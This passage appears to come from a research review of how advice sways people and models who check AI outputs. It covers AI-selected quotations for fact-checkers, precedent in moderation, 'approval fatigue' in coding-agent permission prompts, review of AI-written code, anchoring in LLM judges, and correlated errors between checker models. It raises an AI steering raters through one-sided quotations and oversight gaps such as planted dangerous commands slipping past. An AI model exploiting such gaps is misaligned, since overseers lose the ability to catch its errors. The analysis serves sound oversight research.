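A screen of quotations resembles the Scottish display of past sentences, because in both cases the reviewer gets material and has to draw the conclusion. But a quotation about when a bridge opened bears directly on whether a claim about the bridge is true, whereas a past sentence shows only what another judge decided in a different case.

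Both kinds of display also depend on what the AI selects. Raw search results neither helped nor harmed the raters, so the benefit seems to have come from the quotations the AI picked. An AI that picked only quotations supporting a false claim could steer raters without stating a verdict. The experiment didn't test that directly, because "wrong" in the table refers to the final verdict, and the quotations behind a wrong verdict may still have been accurate and useful.

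In a later round with raters from the same pool, who had become better at the task, the quotations no longer made a detectable difference. Showing raters the full analysis, with verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate than working alone. The study's best overall accuracy was 91.3 per cent, when people with quotations handled the difficult sentences. That round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so some of the improvement on 89.3 per cent may have come from experience.

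### Past decisions on contested content

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, used past cases to guide decisions in content moderation, where people often disagree about what a rule means. They recruited 35 members of three Reddit communities to decide whether to keep or remove comments, and 60 other people to rate the toxicity of social media posts. One version of the task showed participants the written rules, while the other showed them the 15 most similar past cases with their outcomes and had them mark which were good precedents for the new case.

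The software then gave the new case the most common outcome among the precedents the participant had marked. In four of the five groups, these decisions matched the researchers' answer key 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points more often than decisions made with the rules.

Participants also made their own final decision after looking at the past cases. In the four groups that improved, these free decisions were not detectably better than decisions made with the rules. In the fifth group, from a community that judges personal disputes, free decisions improved by 20 points, but the binding ones didn't improve significantly. So in most groups the gain appeared only when the participant lost the final say, and the software was then no longer an advisory tool. This is also a reason to doubt that showing judges past sentences is enough to make sentencing more consistent.

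The gains were in consistency with earlier decisions, which weren't necessarily correct. The answer key was the moderators' actual decisions for the Reddit comments, and the relevant group's average toxicity rating for the posts. If moderators had been wrongly removing comments that criticised a health agency, following precedent would have repeated the mistake and counted as accurate. The past cases also came from the same data as the answer key, which gave them an advantage over written rules that moderators may not have applied faithfully. The difference between consistency and correctness matters less for toxicity, because a community that wants its own standard applied may regard its average opinion as the right answer.

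The evidence is also limited. Each participant judged ten cases, and the result for one Reddit community comes from a single set of ten comments. The four significant results have p-values between 0.010 and 0.045, and at most one would remain significant after a strict correction for making five comparisons.

### Approving what a coding agent does

Coding agents are AI systems that write programs and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests and suggests that manual review can become habitual.

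The approval rate alone can't show whether users review requests carefully, just as a high override rate can't show that doctors dismiss drug alerts carelessly. A user who blocks 30 of 1,000 requests may have stopped every dangerous one, or chosen the 30 at random and stopped hardly any dangerous ones.

In a test reported by the blog Hyrax, people blocked a planted, disguised dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6 per cent). An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. People blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

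These figures are strong evidence that the testers missed most of the planted commands, but weaker evidence about why. The commands were disguised, so even an attentive person might have missed many of them, and the people who got through 50 requests may have differed from those who stopped earlier. Anthropic also published its safety data to justify a new default in which users no longer approve each command, so an independent test would be valuable.

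Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans an agent proposes, and concludes that they read plans carefully but approve individual commands with little scrutiny. That may be right, but plans also give users more to disagree with, and a user can reject a safe plan because it would build the wrong thing.

### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Checking finished code takes longer than approving a command, and agents can produce code faster than colleagues can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a longitudinal study of a company with a "2x" mandate, is named after this imbalance.

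*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) estimated how often people review AI-assisted code by analysing pull requests in the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. A pull request is a proposed change that a colleague can examine before it becomes part of the shared program. Another person formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI.

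That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a small number of prolific people probably account for it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30 per cent. But their rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agents came into use, so AI can't explain all of the difference between them and everyone else. The comparison also misses AI use that leaves no trace, and it counts a review even if the colleague just clicked "approve" after a few seconds.

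Reviewers increasingly use AI themselves. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79 per cent of surveyed developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. Between 39 and 46 per cent used it to draft comments that a person then checked, and 13 to 23 per cent let it comment on its own. When AI comments appeared on code they were reviewing, 89 per cent said they checked whether the comments were valid.

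These figures are shares of developers who do each thing at all, so the 89 per cent is not the share of comments that people check. A reviewer who uses AI to understand a change also sees the AI's account before forming their own view, and seeing advice first can affect how much people rely on it. If the summary leaves out a risky part of the change, the reviewer may never look at that part.

AI help doesn't seem to have solved the problem of volume, since surveyed developers who used AI for review still had difficulty with the number of pull requests. Interviews suggested that being overloaded may be what leads developers to use AI.

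### Do model reviewers avoid anchoring?

A company could avoid relying on tired human checkers by having models grade outputs instead. According to Hyrax, the classifier's block rate stayed flat however long the session lasted. But earlier verdicts affect models too.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts included an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random between 0 and 3.99. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when the prompt included this score. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but close to zero for one of the Llama models. The share of texts that reached the 4 points needed to pass fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1.

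The models' scores clearly depended on the earlier ones, but it is less clear that this was the kind of anchoring found in the dice experiments. The lawyers threw the dice themselves, whereas nothing in the models' input showed that the earlier score was random, and a text that has already failed once is more likely to be poor. The prompt also described the text as a revision and gave the attempt number. In closer tests of selected models, the presence of a failing score mattered much more than its size, whereas a reviewer who anchors on a number should move further for a 1 than for a 3.5. The models may mostly have responded to the fact that the text had failed before.

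Even a sensible response to an earlier verdict can spread errors if the verdict is wrong. Kapetanovic and colleagues also ran tests on industry classification data with human labels. Wrong earlier labels blocked 48 per cent of error corrections and changed 10 per cent of correct judgments to the wrong label. Asking a model to reason step by step did not reduce the effect on numerical scores. Telling it to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the effect either, but it did improve accuracy on the industry data. The effect on scores was weakest for code review, at about 0.05 points on average, but only five of the texts were code.

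Newer models also respond strongly to past cases. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, gave models written policies and requests for refunds or similar benefits. They chose close calls, requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. Each request came with three past cases nearly identical to it, and the researchers changed the decisions recorded for those cases.

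One customer wanted a refund for a game after an update removed its multiplayer mode. DeepSeek denied the request all six times when the past cases were labeled "deny", and approved it all six times when the same cases were labeled "approve". One of those cases involved a player banned from the game, who had no right to a refund under the policy, so the model was following precedents that contradicted the rules it was supposed to apply.

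Across 65 requests under nine public policies, switching the recorded decisions raised approvals by about 42 percentage points for DeepSeek and 33 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The effect would be smaller for ordinary requests, since clear cases leave less room for influence. The models also didn't copy indiscriminately. In a separate run, switching the decisions moved DeepSeek's approvals by 43 points when the recorded cases were near-copies of the request, but by only 9 when they were near-copies of a different request, and a careful judge would also give more weight to a closer match.

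The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When past cases were shown without recorded decisions, DeepSeek approved new requests 26 points less often if their facts supported approval than if they supported denial. For example, a request involving three hours of play may look weak beside three past requests that stayed within a two-hour limit. Approvals fell by about the same amount for requests that human annotators would approve (25 points) and those they would deny (23 points), although both estimates are imprecise. If the comparison had helped the model detect real weaknesses, approvals should have fallen mainly for the requests annotators would deny.

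None of the court studies separated these two effects. In Chen and Li's experiment with Chinese judges, the lenient earlier case also involved a shorter relationship than the case before the judges. If judges compare cases the way DeepSeek seems to, the shorter relationship could have made the longer one look more like "long-term" abuse. Part of the shift might then have come from the earlier case's facts rather than its outcome.

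### How far the comparison with courts goes

Judges and annotators both tend to move towards advice, but judges often have to give reasons that other people can examine, while annotators usually record only a click. Giving reasons doesn't guarantee independence, since some judges cited risk scores only when it suited them, but it lets others ask what a decision was based on. Chen and Zhang's participants left a simple record of their reasons when they marked which precedents applied.

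An appeal lets someone with a stake in the outcome challenge a mistake, but no one plays that role for a mislabelled sentence in a training set. Collecting several labels for each item is the nearest equivalent, but it is a poor substitute for an appeal when the second annotator sees the same suggestion as the first. Once the majority label enters an answer key, a model that disagrees with it is marked wrong even if it is right. Mistakes in code, like those in court, can come to light later because faulty programs can fail tests or crash, though a hidden security flaw may do neither.

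Evidence from courts is hard to apply to people who check AI outputs because their caseloads differ. The Kentucky judges spent a few minutes on each bail decision, whereas a user may approve a command in a second and face dozens more in the same session. Habit probably affects these users more than the fear of blame that may influence judges. But the high volume of AI outputs also makes the influence of advice much easier to measure. A company can plant known errors every day, or show the same output to five people with advice and five without it, whereas a court can't try the same defendant repeatedly.

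The comparison is weakest when the advice comes from a system like the one under review. Two language models may have learned the same false claim from similar data, whereas a risk score, even when it is wrong about a defendant, doesn't tend to share the defendant's mistakes. In Schroeder's study, Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels and 0.44 against those of unaided people. The two models' labels matched each other more closely than either model's matched people's, even though different companies had made the models.

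Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 100 answers, and a second model that checks them usually catches 80 per cent of errors. If the two models' mistakes are independent, the second model misses 4 of the 20. If 10 of the 20 come from falsehoods that both models learned, it misses all 10 of those and 2 of the others, 12 in total. The human checker then sees two models agree on 12 wrong answers and may take this for independent confirmation, as radiologists tend to when an AI agrees with them.

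Choosing an assistant from another company may reduce this overlap, but the agreement between GPT-4 and Llama suggests that some would remain. Tests that use errors invented by researchers may not reveal the problem, because the assistant isn't especially likely to make the same ones. A better test would use real errors that the first model made and experts later found, and compare how many of them reviewers miss with and without the assistant.
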